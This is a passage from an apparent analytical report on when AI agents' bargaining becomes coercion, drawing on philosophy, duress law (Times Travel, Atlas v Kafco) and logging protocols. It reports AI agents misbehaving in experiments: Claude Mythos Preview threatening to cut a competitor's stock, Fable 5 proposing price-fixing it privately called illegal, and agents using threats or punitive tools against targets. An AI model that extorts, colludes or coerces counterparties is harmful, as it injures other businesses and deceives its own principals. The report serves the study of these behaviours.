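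This matters less to an adjudicator than to a philosopher, because an adjudicator needs the word "coercion" only to decide which agreements to cancel. If the supplier has broken its contract and the retailer's agent says "pay compensation or we will take you to court", the supplier may well pay under pressure, but nobody should cancel the settlement. According to Kiener, even opponents of moral baselines often admit that they need some value judgement to explain when coercion invalidates consent.

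Blackmail is harder for a test that looks only at rights. In one of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to report a man's crimes to the police unless he joins a clinical trial. Reporting crimes violates nobody's rights, so some defenders of moral baselines add that a proposal is also illegitimate if it ties a lawful act to an unrelated demand. The misconduct report in the scheduling experiment is similar. If the misconduct had been real, filing the report would have been proper, but offering to withhold it in return for a meeting at 11:00 would not.

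Critics also ask how the speaker came to have so much power. Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers a pittance to destitute people on an island while preventing them from building boats. The offer improves on their present situation, but he compares it with their situation had the employer not interfered, and concludes that it coerces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests instead that blocking the boats is the coercive act and that the offer only exploits it. On either view, an adjudicator should look at what the supplier did before it named its price.

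Joan McGregor goes further and says that using superior bargaining power, whatever its origin, can be coercion if the weaker party depends on the stronger one and the stronger one controls whether it suffers a serious harm. In the simulated vending market, Claude Mythos Preview made a competitor dependent by selling it stock, then threatened to stop. On Zimmerman's view, that would be coercion if the model had also kept other wholesalers away. On McGregor's, it might be coercion even if the model hadn't, provided that losing the stock was a serious enough harm. Her condition has merit, but an adjudicator that applied it broadly would have to reopen many small firms' contracts with large ones. Whether a supplier blocked its customer's alternatives is a narrower question, and the supplier's earlier conduct can help answer it.

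### What the speaker would rather do

Game theorists start from the speaker's incentives. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) defines a threat as an assertion that one will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do" if the other party makes the wrong move. When the speaker would want to act anyway, Schelling prefers the word "warning". A landowner warns a trespasser if she says she will call the police, but threatens him if she says she will shoot. A true warning can help both sides avoid an outcome that neither wants.

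*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* applies a similar definition to AI agents, describing the threatened act as one that harms the target and in which the threatener would "otherwise not be interested". In *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, Elhauge (2016) similarly argues that the law should treat a threat of lawful action as coercive only if it is contrived, meaning that the action would not have happened if threats had been impossible. This fits blackmail well, because many blackmailers would not otherwise have bothered to report anything.

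These definitions suit software because it can apply them to a table of payoffs without a theory of rights. If the supplier's only alternative is the buyer offering $0.95, it would rather continue selling at $1.00, so its threat to stop is a threat in Schelling's sense, whether or not a contract is in force. Threatening sabotage also qualifies, assuming that false orders take the supplier effort and earn it nothing.

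The buyer at $1.30 changes the result, because the supplier can now earn $500 a month by leaving. If the supplier left without saying anything, the retailer would earn nothing, but because the supplier's agent speaks first, the retailer can pay $1.40 and keep $200. If the retailer offers $1.35 instead, the supplier would earn $550 by accepting, which is more than the $500 from its other buyer. So if it says that it will leave for anything under $1.40, it is threatening to do something it would rather not do. Its demand therefore rests on a warning up to $1.30 and on a threat for the last ten cents.

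Few people would want to cancel a deal over those ten cents. Hagglers pretend to be ready to walk away, so by Schelling's definition most of them are making threats. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts this and describes negotiation as a series of threats from both sides. It distinguishes extortion by adding conditions that compare each outcome with a default, which is what happens if the extorter does nothing. The table applies the main conditions to the supplier, first with continued trade at $1.00 as the default and then with no trade.

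| Condition for extortion | Default: trade at $1.00 | Default: no trade |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender is the supplier's best outcome | Yes, $600 | Yes, $600 |
| Surrender is worse for the retailer than the default | Yes, $200 against $600 | No, $200 against $0 |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the supplier than the default | Yes, $150 against $200 | No, $150 either way |
| Carrying out the threat is worse for the retailer than the default | Yes, $0 against $600 | No, $0 either way |

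The supplier makes the same statement and faces the same prices in both columns, but the demand meets every condition in one column and only one condition in the other. The game-theoretic approach therefore still has the baseline problem, under a different name.

Negotiators know that the default is open to dispute. In one of the post's examples, a company wants to cut wages. The union says that decent pay is the company's long-standing policy, while the managers say that the default is a profitable company and that their industry is in decline. Another negotiator says that he would personally accept the terms, but that his president is crazy and needs some concession. He presents the harm as something that would happen by itself, and himself as helping to contain it.

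### Credible threats and a taste for punishment

Schelling's definition also misses threats that the speaker would be happy to carry out. Suppose the contract is in force at $1.00 and the buyer offering $1.30 turns up. The supplier would gain $300 a month by breaking its promise, before any compensation it had to pay. Its announcement therefore counts as a warning under Schelling's definition, even though the retailer has a right to the deliveries. An adjudicator that relied on this definition would protect the retailer only if the supplier was bluffing. Whether cancelling the new price would help against a supplier that is willing to leave is a separate question about remedies.

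A speaker can also create the preference. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observes that threats are usually implausible because carrying them out would hurt the threatener, and lists four ways to overcome this. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, stake something it would lose by backing down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, whether or not it is.

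Schelling notes that if a threatener commits itself to carrying out a threat before it speaks, its message is in effect a warning, because the commitment has already changed its incentives. A supplier that has set its ordering system to halt deliveries automatically could therefore truthfully say that it is only passing on information.

People can easily give an AI agent a preference for punishing others. The supplier could instruct its agent to treat every punished refusal as worth an extra $100. Stopping deliveries would then be worth $250 to the agent and continuing only $200, so the agent would prefer to stop. By Schelling's definition, the threat would now be a warning, although the supplier would still lose $50 a month if its agent stopped deliveries.

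Elhauge's counterfactual works against both tricks if applied to the arrangement as well as the act. The supplier almost certainly would not have automated the halt, or written that instruction, if doing so could not influence anybody, so the threat is contrived.

This is harder to answer for a preference that a model picked up in training. If retaliation earned rewards, the model may have learned to retaliate without anybody choosing that. One could argue that the preference exists only because it influenced others, but showing this would take evidence about the training that an adjudicator is unlikely to get. The *Coercion* handout describes a human version of the problem that Nozick had trouble with. An employer would rather close the business than work with a union, and he truthfully says so before the vote in order to influence the result. Whether this is a threat or a warning is still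 disputed.

### Where the tests agree

The table compares the tests on the four versions. The column on rights uses only the first part of Wertheimer's test.

| Version | What the retailer could predict | What the retailer had a right to | What the supplier would rather do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract in force, other buyer at $0.95 | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Contract expired, other buyer at $0.95 | Threat | Hard bargain | Threat |
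| Sabotage | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Contract expired, other buyer at $1.30 | Depends on the forecast | Hard bargain | Warning up to $1.30 |

The forecast in the last row depends on what the forecaster knows. A forecaster who extrapolated from past months would predict more deliveries at $1.00, but one who knew about the better offer would predict that the supplier would leave.

The disagreement is over the case where the contract has expired and the supplier's alternative buyer is a poor one, which is probably common in business. Rights seem the best guide here. If an adjudicator cancelled the new price, a supplier could not safely charge a regular customer more until it had found somebody who would pay more, and buyers would have a reason to search every negotiation for a bluff. Relying on rights leaves a retailer that built its business on an informal understanding unprotected, though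 it could have asked for a contract.

An adjudicator could therefore start with the parties' rights and turn to Elhauge's counterfactual when an agent has threatened something lawful but unrelated to the deal, such as a misconduct report. In most price disputes, the adjudicator would then not need to estimate the supplier's private alternatives.

### Writing the baseline down in advance

For AI agents, the parties or the marketplace operator could fix the baseline before anybody makes an offer. The baseline may not need to be perfect. *Extortion and trade negotiations* argues that having a default matters more than having exactly the right one, because people can adjust to a default once they know it. No published protocol appears to fix a baseline for threats yet, but the cases above suggest what such a protocol should contain.

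It would need a list of existing contracts, with the price, the end date and the notice that each side must give before it stops trading. The list alone would distinguish the contract in force from the expired one. A notice period would also give the retailer time to look for another source, so refusing would be more reasonable.

Where no contract applies, the baseline could be no trade. If the retailer accepts $1.40 after its contract expires, it is then $200 a month better off than the baseline, so its complaint fails. Both agents would know this rule beforehand, and a retailer that dislikes it could sign a longer contract while it still has other suppliers.

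The protocol would also need to list permitted acts and specify whether an agent may use each one as a bargaining chip. Agents could be allowed to refuse to trade, deal with somebody else or take a genuine claim to the adjudicator, and to use any of these as a bargaining chip. They would be allowed to report misconduct, but not to trade silence for better terms. Interfering with the other side's systems would be forbidden altogether. Agents could also lodge their outside offers with the mediator, so that a supplier that claims to have a buyer at $1.30 can later prove it.

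Because agents exchange so many messages, a language model will often have to compare each one with this baseline. *How LLMs distinguish threats from offers* (Karbing, Torr and Hammond, listed as forthcoming in 2026) addresses this ability. Smith and colleagues describe it as a study of how LLM agents reason about threats and offers rather than how effectively they use them. One method in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* already does a narrower form of detection. It first asks a model whether a scenario contains a threat against the harmless extra goal, in this case a threat to burn money. On 101 scenarios, the full method made agents respond as intended much more reliably than a simple prompt did. But spotting a threat to burn money is probably much easier than deciding whether a supplier may stop its deliveries.

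An agent can also use pressure to shape the written baseline. If the two agents negotiate it themselves, a supplier whose customer has no alternative can insist on a one-day notice period, and acting on that notice later will be within the rules. A marketplace operator could reduce this risk by setting the same minimum terms for everyone before agents negotiate.

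## What contract law requires before it sets an agreement aside for duress

Courts distinguish threats from hard bargaining whenever a party claims duress, so an adjudicator of AI agents' agreements could start from the courts' procedure. Until the 1970s, English law normally let a party escape a contract for duress only if the threat was against a person. English courts first recognized economic duress, which covers threats to a party's business or finances, in two decisions that decade.

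The leading recent case is the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation (Respondent) v Times Travel (UK) Ltd (Appellant)* (2021), or Times Travel for short. In it, Lord Burrows lists what a claimant must establish:

1. The other party made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure.
2. That pressure caused the claimant to enter the contract.
3. In cases of economic duress, the claimant had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

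For duress, section 175 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, requires an improper threat that induced a party's agreement and left that party no reasonable alternative.

Neither list includes protest, but a prompt protest is evidence that the threat caused the agreement, and a party that stays silent for too long may lose its right to cancel.

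### Illegitimate pressure

In Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation (1983), a federation of unions "blacked" a ship by getting port workers to refuse to handle her. To get the ship released, her owners made several payments, including one to the federation's welfare fund. The House of Lords held that the owners could recover the welfare fund payment. Lord Diplock explained that the owners had known what they were agreeing to, but their consent was defective because of the pressure behind it, "which the law does not regard as legitimate". Lord Scarman added that a threat of unlawful action is always illegitimate, and that a threat of lawful action can be too, depending on the demand.

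Breaking a contract counts as unlawful in the law of duress. In Atlas Express v Kafco (1989), Atlas, a haulage firm, had agreed to deliver basketware to Woolworths shops for Kafco, a small importer, at £1.10 a carton. Atlas's manager had expected at least 400 cartons a load, but the first load had only 200. Atlas then sent an empty lorry with a new agreement that set a minimum charge of £440 a load, twice the original price for 200 cartons. The driver had been told to leave without the goods unless Kafco signed. Kafco depended on the Woolworths order and could not find another carrier in time, so it signed, but later refused to pay the extra. The judge held that Kafco did not have to pay it. Atlas's demand is almost the same as the supplier's demand for $1.40 while its contract at $1.00 is still in force.

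Section 176 of the Restatement divides improper threats into two groups. The first consists of threats to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), to have somebody prosecuted, to sue in bad faith, or to breach the duty of good faith under a contract with the recipient. Threats in the second group are improper only if the resulting deal is unfair. They include threats made more effective by the threatener's earlier unfair dealing, and threats that would hurt the recipient without significantly benefiting the threatener, a category that resembles Schelling's definition of a threat.

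In both countries, the retailer has a good case if the contract is in force or if the supplier threatens sabotage. If the contract has expired, an English court would almost certainly uphold the new price, because Lord Hodge accepts in Times Travel that even a monopoly supplier can demand a premium as a condition of trading. In an American court, if the supplier's only other buyer offers $0.95, stopping deliveries would not benefit the supplier. The retailer could then at least argue that the threat belongs to the second group, provided it could show that $1.40 is unfair.

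The pressure must also come from a person, not just from circumstances. *Economic duress as contextual disqualification* (Kiener and Patterson, 2026) discusses an American case in which the owners of a painting had sold it under difficult conditions to secure their safety. The court refused to undo the sale because the defendant had not caused the pressure. Kiener and Patterson defend this rule with Alan Wertheimer's argument that people in desperate situations especially need the power to make binding agreements. A retailer about to run out of stock would struggle to find a seller if its desperation were enough to cancel the purchase later.

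### Threats to do something lawful

Most of the difficulty arises in Scarman's second category. In CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher (1994), a cigarette distributor delivered a consignment to the wrong warehouse of one of its customers, and thieves stole it. The distributor mistakenly believed that the loss fell on the customer, so it demanded the £17,000 price and threatened to stop giving the customer credit. It was legally entitled to withdraw credit, and it was the only distributor of some of the most popular brands. The customer paid and then sued to recover the money. The Court of Appeal ruled against the customer, even though the distributor knew by then that its claim had been wrong. Lord Justice Steyn considered it critical that the distributor had honestly believed in its claim when it demanded payment.

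Times Travel, a travel agent in Birmingham, sold almost nothing except tickets for flights to Pakistan on the country's national airline, then the only one flying there directly from the UK. The agent claimed that the airline owed it commission, and the trial judge later upheld its largest claim, worth about £1.2 million. In September 2012, the airline gave notice to end the contract and cut the agent's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, both of which the contract allowed. The airline then offered a new contract that required the agent to give up its claims. One of the agent's two directors asked to take a draft away and get legal advice, but the airline refused, and the agent signed.

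All five judges of the UK Supreme Court held that this was not duress but accepted that a lawful threat can occasionally amount to duress between businesses. They disagreed about what would have changed the result.

Lord Burrows would have let the agent cancel if the airline had deliberately created or increased the agent's vulnerability and had made its demand in bad faith, meaning that it did not genuinely believe it had a defence to the claims. The airline met the first condition by cutting the tickets. But the trial judge had found that it did believe it had a defence to the largest claim, and the agent had not proved bad faith about the rest, so the agent's case failed.

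Lord Hodge, with whom the other three judges agreed, thought even a demand in bad faith would not have been enough. The threatener must also have applied the pressure in a reprehensible way, and cutting the ticket allocation was only a "hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power". He found two kinds of case in which English claimants had succeeded. In one, someone exploited knowledge of a crime by the claimant or a close relative. In the other, someone who already faced a legal claim used illegitimate means to force the claimant to drop it.

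Two cases illustrate the second kind. In Borrelli v Ting (2010), the former chairman of a collapsed company used forgery and false evidence to block a plan that its liquidators needed to raise money, until they agreed not to pursue him. In a 2012 case, the owners of the ship *Cenk Kaptanoglu* broke their contract by hiring it out to somebody else. They promised the original customers a replacement and full compensation, so the customers did not look for another ship. When it was too late to find one, the owners offered the replacement only if the customers gave up their claims.

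| Facts | Lord Burrows | Lord Hodge and the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Borrelli and the *Cenk Kaptanoglu* | Duress | Duress |
| Times Travel, as it happened | No duress | No duress |
| Times Travel, if the airline had known it had no defence | Duress | No duress |
| CTN, if the distributor had known it was owed nothing | Duress | No duress |

Lord Hodge argued that demanding the surrender of a claim is no different in principle from demanding money for a new contract, which everyone accepts is allowed. He also doubted that claimants could often prove what a company believed, because its lawyers may only estimate its chance of being right. Lord Burrows replied that the two demands differ because the first involves dishonesty about an existing right. He thought "reprehensible" was far too vague a standard for businesses to plan around.

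The majority's view is the law in England, but Lord Burrows's test may suit software better because AI agents sometimes leave evidence of what they believed. Fable 5, for example, called price-fixing illegal in its private reasoning before proposing it, and few human negotiators would write that down. Such reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so it should not settle the matter alone. Lord Burrows would still require the claimant to prove bad faith, but the more unreasonable the threatener's supposed belief, the more evidence he would want before accepting that it was sincere.

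### Causation

The standard of causation depends on the kind of threat. In Barton v Armstrong, the two men were major shareholders in a company, and Barton was its managing director. Armstrong threatened to have Barton murdered unless he signed a deed under which Armstrong would receive $320,000 and leave the board. The trial judge believed Barton about the threats but found that he had signed mainly for commercial reasons. The New South Wales Court of Appeal ruled against Barton because he had not proved that he would have refused to sign without the threats.

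The Privy Council reversed this in *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), a final appeal heard in London. The threats only had to be one of Barton's reasons for signing, even if he also had good commercial reasons. According to LawTeacher's *Alexander Barton v Armstrong*, the burden of proof also moved to Armstrong, who had to prove that duress had not made Barton sign.

Duress is harder for claimants to prove in economic cases. In 1991, Lord Goff required the pressure to be "a significant cause" of the contract. According to a student summary from Oxford University Press, the standard is higher, and the claimant must show at least "but for" causation, meaning that they would not have agreed without the threat. A threat to property, according to the same summary, must be a significant reason for the agreement, but courts readily infer that it was.

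Suppose the supplier's agent threatens to stop deliveries and also shows a genuine invoice proving that its costs have risen. The retailer's agent would have accepted $1.40 because of the invoice alone. The retailer could still cancel under the standard in Barton if the threat also influenced its agent, but it could not cancel under the "but for" standard.

Most threats between AI agents concern money or access to a service, so the stricter standard would probably apply to them. It is less clear which standard would apply to sabotage, because a threat to wipe the retailer's stock database looks more like a threat to property than a threat to withhold supplies does. The retailer's lawyers would have good reason to describe it that way.

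When American courts decide whether a threat induced an agreement, they consider its effect on the person who actually received it. *Duress by Threat* (2016), a textbook chapter, explains that it doesn't matter if this person is unusually timid. If courts took the same approach to software, a supplier accused of threatening a retailer's AI model could not defend itself by showing that a tougher model would have refused. An adjudicator would have to examine the retailer's own model, with the version and instructions in use at the time. Estimating what that model would have done without the threat is a separate problem.

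### No reasonable alternative

A timid claimant can still lose at the next step if it had an alternative to giving in. *Duress by Threat* gives the example of a supplier that threatens to hold up necessary goods unless the buyer pays more than the contract price. The buyer was not under duress if it could get identical goods from somebody else.

In Austin Instrument v Loral (1971), Loral was making equipment for the US Navy with parts it bought from Austin. Austin threatened to stop deliveries unless Loral paid more for parts under the existing contract, including those already delivered, and gave it all of a second contract. According to PastPaperHero's *Austin Instrument, Inc. v. Loral Corp*, substitute suppliers could not deliver in time, and Loral might have owed damages or lost the Navy contracts if it was late. New York's highest court found economic duress and ordered restitution.

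A party's reasonable alternative may be to do without the deal. In Dold v Murphy (2020), a New Zealand case, three men had an offer of 112 million Australian dollars for their company. Murphy, who owned 6.2% of it, would not sell unless the other two each paid him an extra 2 million. They paid, and one of them later sued to recover his share. The court held that Murphy was entitled to pursue his own interests. Lord Burrows adds that the other two apparently had a reasonable alternative, because they could have kept their shares.

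AI agents negotiate quickly, which makes it harder to judge whether a party lacked alternatives. The retailer's agent might have found another supplier or asked a human for help if it had had an hour. If the supplier's agent demanded an answer within ten seconds, the court would need to ask whether the deadline had a commercial purpose. A retailer that gave its agent no means of contacting anybody might also be responsible for its own lack of alternatives.

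### Protest and affirmation

Courts look at whether the claimant protested, whether it had another course open to it, such as an adequate legal remedy, whether it had independent advice, and whether it tried to get out of the contract afterwards. The usual source for these factors is the Privy Council's *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979). The customers in the *Cenk Kaptanoglu* case had good evidence of the first factor, since they accepted the owners' offer under protest and explained that the matter was urgent and that they needed to limit their losses.

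A party that has escaped the pressure must choose between cancelling the contract and keeping it. Keeping it is called affirmation, and a party can affirm by its conduct. In one of the first English cases on economic duress, North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai (1979), a shipyard demanded an extra 10% for a tanker it had already agreed to build. The buyers needed the ship and agreed. The judge accepted that this was duress, but held that the buyers had affirmed the new price because they made the final payments without protest and waited about eight months after delivery before claiming the money back.

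In Stott v Merit Investment (1988), a Canadian employee with a stronger moral claim also lost because his later conduct affirmed the contract. His manager had confronted him without notice and got him to sign a promise to pay a client's debt. The employee had no chance to consult a lawyer and reasonably feared for his job. The court would have granted him relief if he had not affirmed the contract.

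Lord Diplock's account in Universe Tankships limits this rule to affirmation made after the pressure has stopped operating on the claimant's mind. A retailer that still has no other supplier could reasonably argue, even months later, that it remains under pressure. But the retailer would be safer protesting in writing as soon as it can do so without losing its deliveries.

### What cancellation does

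Duress normally makes a contract voidable, meaning it stands until the wronged party cancels it. Section 174 of the Restatement covers a rare exception. If somebody physically forces another person to sign, the agreement is void and never had legal effect. LibreTexts' *Duress and Undue Influence* quotes the Restatement's description of the person forced to sign as "a mere mechanical instrument". The phrase describes somebody whose body carries out an act he never intended, so it doesn't cover every agent just because software is mechanical. An agent that weighs a threat and accepts is doing roughly what its principal deployed it to do. The comparison would fit much better if an intruder took control of the retailer's agent and sent the acceptance.

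Treating the contract as voidable lets the victim choose whether to keep it. The retailer might want to, because $1.40 could be a bargain by the time its lawyers discover the threat. If the contract were void, the supplier could also walk away from the deal it had extorted.

Rescission, or cancellation of the contract, is available for duress whether or not the parties have already performed, according to Williston in *Generally Duress Makes A Contract Voidable*. Each party returns what it received, or its value. If the retailer has paid $1.40 a unit for three monthly deliveries under a contract that promised $1.00, rescinding the increase restores the old price and entitles the retailer to a $1,200 refund. If no earlier contract existed and the supplier had threatened sabotage, rescission would leave no agreed price. The retailer has presumably sold the goods by then, so it would owe their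 reasonable value and get back the rest of what it paid.

A claimant cannot set aside an agreement for duress and keep the parts it likes. The travel agent in Times Travel had also won at trial on a separate promise connected with the new contract. The judge made it choose between enforcing that promise and rescinding the contract. It chose rescission, which the higher courts then denied.

A victim of duress can lose the right to recover goods once an innocent third party has bought them. Suppose threats make the retailer's agent sell some stock cheaply, and the buyer resells it to a shop that pays a fair price and does not know about the threats. If the first sale is voidable and the retailer has not yet cancelled it, the shop normally keeps the stock, and the retailer has to claim its value from whoever made the threats. If the first sale is void, the shop normally does not become the owner.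 Software agents could resell goods several times in a minute, so victims may often cancel too late to recover them.

The threat can also come from a third party. Under section 175 of the Restatement, the contract still stands if the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and gave value or relied on the deal. So if a third party threatened the retailer's agent into buying from an innocent supplier, the supplier could hold the retailer to the contract.

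### Whose will counts when an AI agent agrees

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, approved a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The model law is a template and has no legal force until a state enacts it. The official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes a system's actions to the person who uses the system to perform them, so an agent's acceptance of an offer counts as its principal's acceptance.

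This makes duress awkward to apply, because the retailer's managers may have been asleep when the supplier's agent made its threat. The drafters considered a rule about the state of mind of someone who uses an automated system. One suggestion was to infer it from the system's design and the circumstances in which it was put into operation. They omitted the rule and left the question to judges. The suggestion would not help the retailer much, because the retailer designed and started its agent before the threat was made.

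It is better to judge duress by the threatener's conduct than by the victim's fear. Kiener and Patterson argue that duress depends on whether the threatener has disqualified itself from claiming rights under the contract. They use two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty. In the first, a customer of a struggling nightclub asks to enter the VIP area and says he will stop coming if refused, which would cost the club $1,000. In the second, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner feels the same pressure in both cases, but only the second threat invalidates the owner's consent.

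Kiener and Patterson write about people and businesses, not AI, but their argument applies well to software. A court would have to decide whether the supplier behaved illegitimately and whether its threat influenced the agent's acceptance. Neither question depends on whether the agent can feel afraid.

The Model Law's articles on validity leave the retailer free to claim duress. Article 5 only bars a court from refusing to enforce a contract on the sole ground that no human reviewed it. The guide gives mistake and force majeure (an outside event that prevents performance) as examples of existing rules that still apply. It does not mention duress, but nothing in the articles excludes it. Article 10 also helps the retailer, because under it the supplier cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely by pointing out that its agent did it.

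### Threats against the agent alone

A threat like the misconduct report in the scheduling experiment might get an agent suspended without doing its principal much harm. The English case Mutual Finance v John Wetton and Sons (1937) suggests that the principal might still have a remedy. A finance company implied that it would prosecute a man for forgery unless his family's firm guaranteed a debt. His brother signed for the firm because he feared that a prosecution would kill their sick father. The court set aside the firm's guarantee, even though the threat worked through its representative's private fears.

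The comparison with Mutual Finance is limited because the brother had a father to protect, while an agent's registration is worth protecting only insofar as it serves somebody's purposes or training has led the agent to protect it. Mutual Finance also was not an economic duress case, so the firm did not have to show that it lacked a reasonable alternative. A principal who could have sent another agent might be unable to show that.

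The law on bribery may offer a closer parallel. If a supplier secretly pays a buyer's human agent, the buyer can usually rescind the resulting contract. A threat to have an AI agent suspended similarly gives the agent a reason to act against its principal. No rule yet extends this reasoning to software, but such a rule would protect principals without requiring a court to decide whether an agent has interests of its own.

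### Protest, affirmation and authority for software

If the retailer's agent writes "we accept under protest", the protest should count as the retailer's own. In the Model Law, "action" covers statements, demands and notices, and article 7 attributes these to the agent's user just as it attributes an acceptance.

The same rule can hurt the retailer. After accepting $1.40, its agent might confirm the price, place new orders and pay invoices for months, all of which looks like affirmation. The retailer would argue that it did not know about the threat. Courts usually treat conduct as affirmation only if the party knew the relevant facts, but they also often attribute a human agent's knowledge to the principal. If they did the same for software agents, the retailer might affirm a coerced contract before any person had read the record. UNCITRAL leaves these legal consequences to each country's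 law. A cautious principal could authorise its agent to protest but not to affirm, and tell its trading partners so in advance.

The parties can also settle some of these questions by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, have drafted terms for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. Under these terms, the parties promise not to challenge a contract solely because no human supervised the system, but they can still challenge it on any other ground the applicable law allows. Two firms could include the terms in a framework agreement, or a platform could impose them on its users. The institute has not yet approved the draft.

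The draft also offers several definitions of an "unexpected outcome", for which the parties can limit a user's responsibility. Under one of them, an outcome is unexpected if the system departs from the parameters or objectives that its user set. If the retailer had set a maximum price of $1.10, its agent's acceptance of $1.40 would qualify, and the retailer might avoid the price without proving a threat. Article 8 of the Model Law, which states can choose to leave out, is narrower. It applies only if the user could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. It is unlikely to cover an agent that pays $1.40 to keep $200 of profit, because a user could reasonably expect that. It would be much more likely to cover an agent that agreed to pay $5.00 for goods that resell at $1.60.

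### The evidence each element needs

An adjudicator applying these rules to the supplier and the retailer would need evidence on the following questions.

| Legal element | Question about evidence |
|---|---|
| Attribution | Which firm used each agent, and what had it authorised the agent to do? |
| Threat or pressure | Which messages or acts told the retailer's agent that refusing would leave it worse off? |
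| Threat of an unlawful act | Would stopping deliveries have broken a contract that was in force that day, or would the threatened act have broken some other law? |
| Threat of a lawful act | Did the supplier know that it had no right to what it demanded, and what had it done to weaken the retailer's position? |
| Causation | What would this version of the retailer's agent, with the same instructions and information, have done without the threat? |
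| No reasonable alternative | Which suppliers, legal remedies or people could the agent have reached before the deadline? |
| Protest | When did the agent or its principal first object, and could either have objected earlier without suffering the threatened harm? |
| Affirmation | What did the retailer do after the pressure ended, and who knew about the threat by then? |
| Restitution | What did each firm pay or deliver, and what was it worth? |
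| Third parties | Who has since acquired the goods, what did they pay, and what did they know? |

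## Recording the negotiation and letting a threatened agent report safely

An adjudicator can answer the legal questions about duress only if someone has kept the evidence. Two AI agents can save every word of their negotiation at almost no cost. However, the firms behind them may want to keep their logs private, and a supplier planning a threat has good reason to make it where it won't be recorded.

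### What to record

| Item | Question it helps answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Every message, with the sender's signature and an independent time stamp | What did each agent say, and how long did the other have to answer? | Prototype for signatures, draft specification for time stamps |
| Tool calls that impose costs, and the alerts they trigger | Did an agent carry out a threat, or make one by acting? | Done in experiments |
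| Each agent's authority | Had the principal allowed its agent to accept these terms? | Prototype |
| Existing contracts and notice periods | What did the supplier owe the retailer on the day of the demand? | Proposal |
| A sealed statement of each side's alternatives, made before bargaining | Could the retailer have refused, and did the supplier really have another buyer? | Proposal that uses established cryptography |
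| Each agent's model version, instructions and saved state | What would the agent have done without the threat? | Partly done in experiments |

Signed messages are the easiest part. MACH Alliance's *When Your Agent Negotiates Against Someone Else's* (2026) describes a prototype in which a retailer's agent bargains with several suppliers' agents over a batch of tents. Each side keeps a signed record of its own half of the conversation and chains the entries together, so later edits are obvious. If the two halves contain the same terms, they prove the deal without a shared database. The prototype also records talks that end in a walk-away or a timeout. An adjudicator would want these records too, because a supplier may make the same threat to three retailers and succeed with only one.

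The supplier could still refuse to hand over its half of the record. The retailer's agent should therefore keep the signed messages it receives as well as those it sends, so that the supplier can't destroy the evidence of a threat by deleting its own log.

Time stamps need an independent issuer. *ATXN* (Stone, 2026), a draft specification for transactions between agents, requires signatures from three of five time-stamping authorities for all but the simplest transactions. A supplier colluding with only one authority could therefore not backdate another buyer's offer. Stone submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual, and it has not been adopted as a standard.

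ATXN also covers authority. The principal signs a statement of what it wants and the most it will spend, and a second signed document limits what the agent may do. The record ATXN defines contains only the authorisations, the payment, proof of delivery and a period for revoking the deal. It would not reveal a threat, because it leaves out the bargaining messages. A companion draft, Stone's *ADRP* (2026), acknowledges that valid cryptographic proof does not show that a contract was satisfied. Another draft, the *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025), adds rules for submitting evidence and tracking who has held it.

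A record of messages alone would miss many threats. In the three review environments that Smith and colleagues tested, the attacker used its tools to penalize the target in 65% of coercion transcripts but made a conditional threat in only 54%. The target learned about these penalties from system alerts, so the record should also include those alerts. Logs of actions still need interpretation. The Claude models used a punitive tool in about a quarter of their transcripts, almost always to log a code review as a release blocker, which is a routine step in software development and may not have been pressure.

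Alternatives are harder to record, because negotiators want to hide them. A party can commit to a fact without revealing it by sending a hash, a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a text but nobody can feasibly reverse. Before bargaining, the supplier's agent would write "best other offer: $0.95", add a long random number, and send the hash of the whole text to the mediator. Without the random number, anyone who saw the hash could find the price by trying every value from $0.01 to $2.00. If the supplier's agent later claims to have a buyer at $1.30, an adjudicator can order it to produce the original text and check that it matches the hash.

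A matching hash proves that the statement is unchanged, but the statement may have been false when it was sealed. The supplier has a reason to seal a flattering figure, and the retailer has a reason to claim it has no other source. Each should attach supporting documents, such as the other buyer's signed offer, and file an update when its situation changes.

### Threats outside the recorded channel

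Suppose the supplier delivers Monday's order six hours late without explanation, and on Tuesday its agent politely asks for $1.40. The recorded messages contain no threat, even if the delay was meant as one. A threat could also go unrecorded if the supplier's sales manager phoned the retailer or a second agent wrote from another account.

A marketplace could require all contact about a deal to go through one channel. Contact anywhere else would then break the rules whatever its content, which would make violations easier to prove, because it is often easier to show that a message exists than to show what it meant. The rule suits agents that meet only in the marketplace better than regular trading partners, who have to talk about late deliveries and unpaid invoices anyway and could make a threat in any of those conversations.

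Both sides could also sign a declaration of any outside contact when they reach an agreement. A false declaration would give the adjudicator a specific claim to test. But a supplier that can extort $1.40 can probably also extort a declaration that reports no outside contact, so an omission by the retailer's agent shouldn't count heavily against the retailer.

Logs from the affected systems help most with threats made through actions rather than words. A carrier's records might show that Monday's lorry was loaded on time and then stood in the yard for six hours, which had never happened before. A log would be better evidence if the company that hosts the system held it, rather than the agent's own company. If a supplier threatens to flood a retailer's ordering system with false orders, for example, the retailer could fabricate a few in its own database and blame the supplier.

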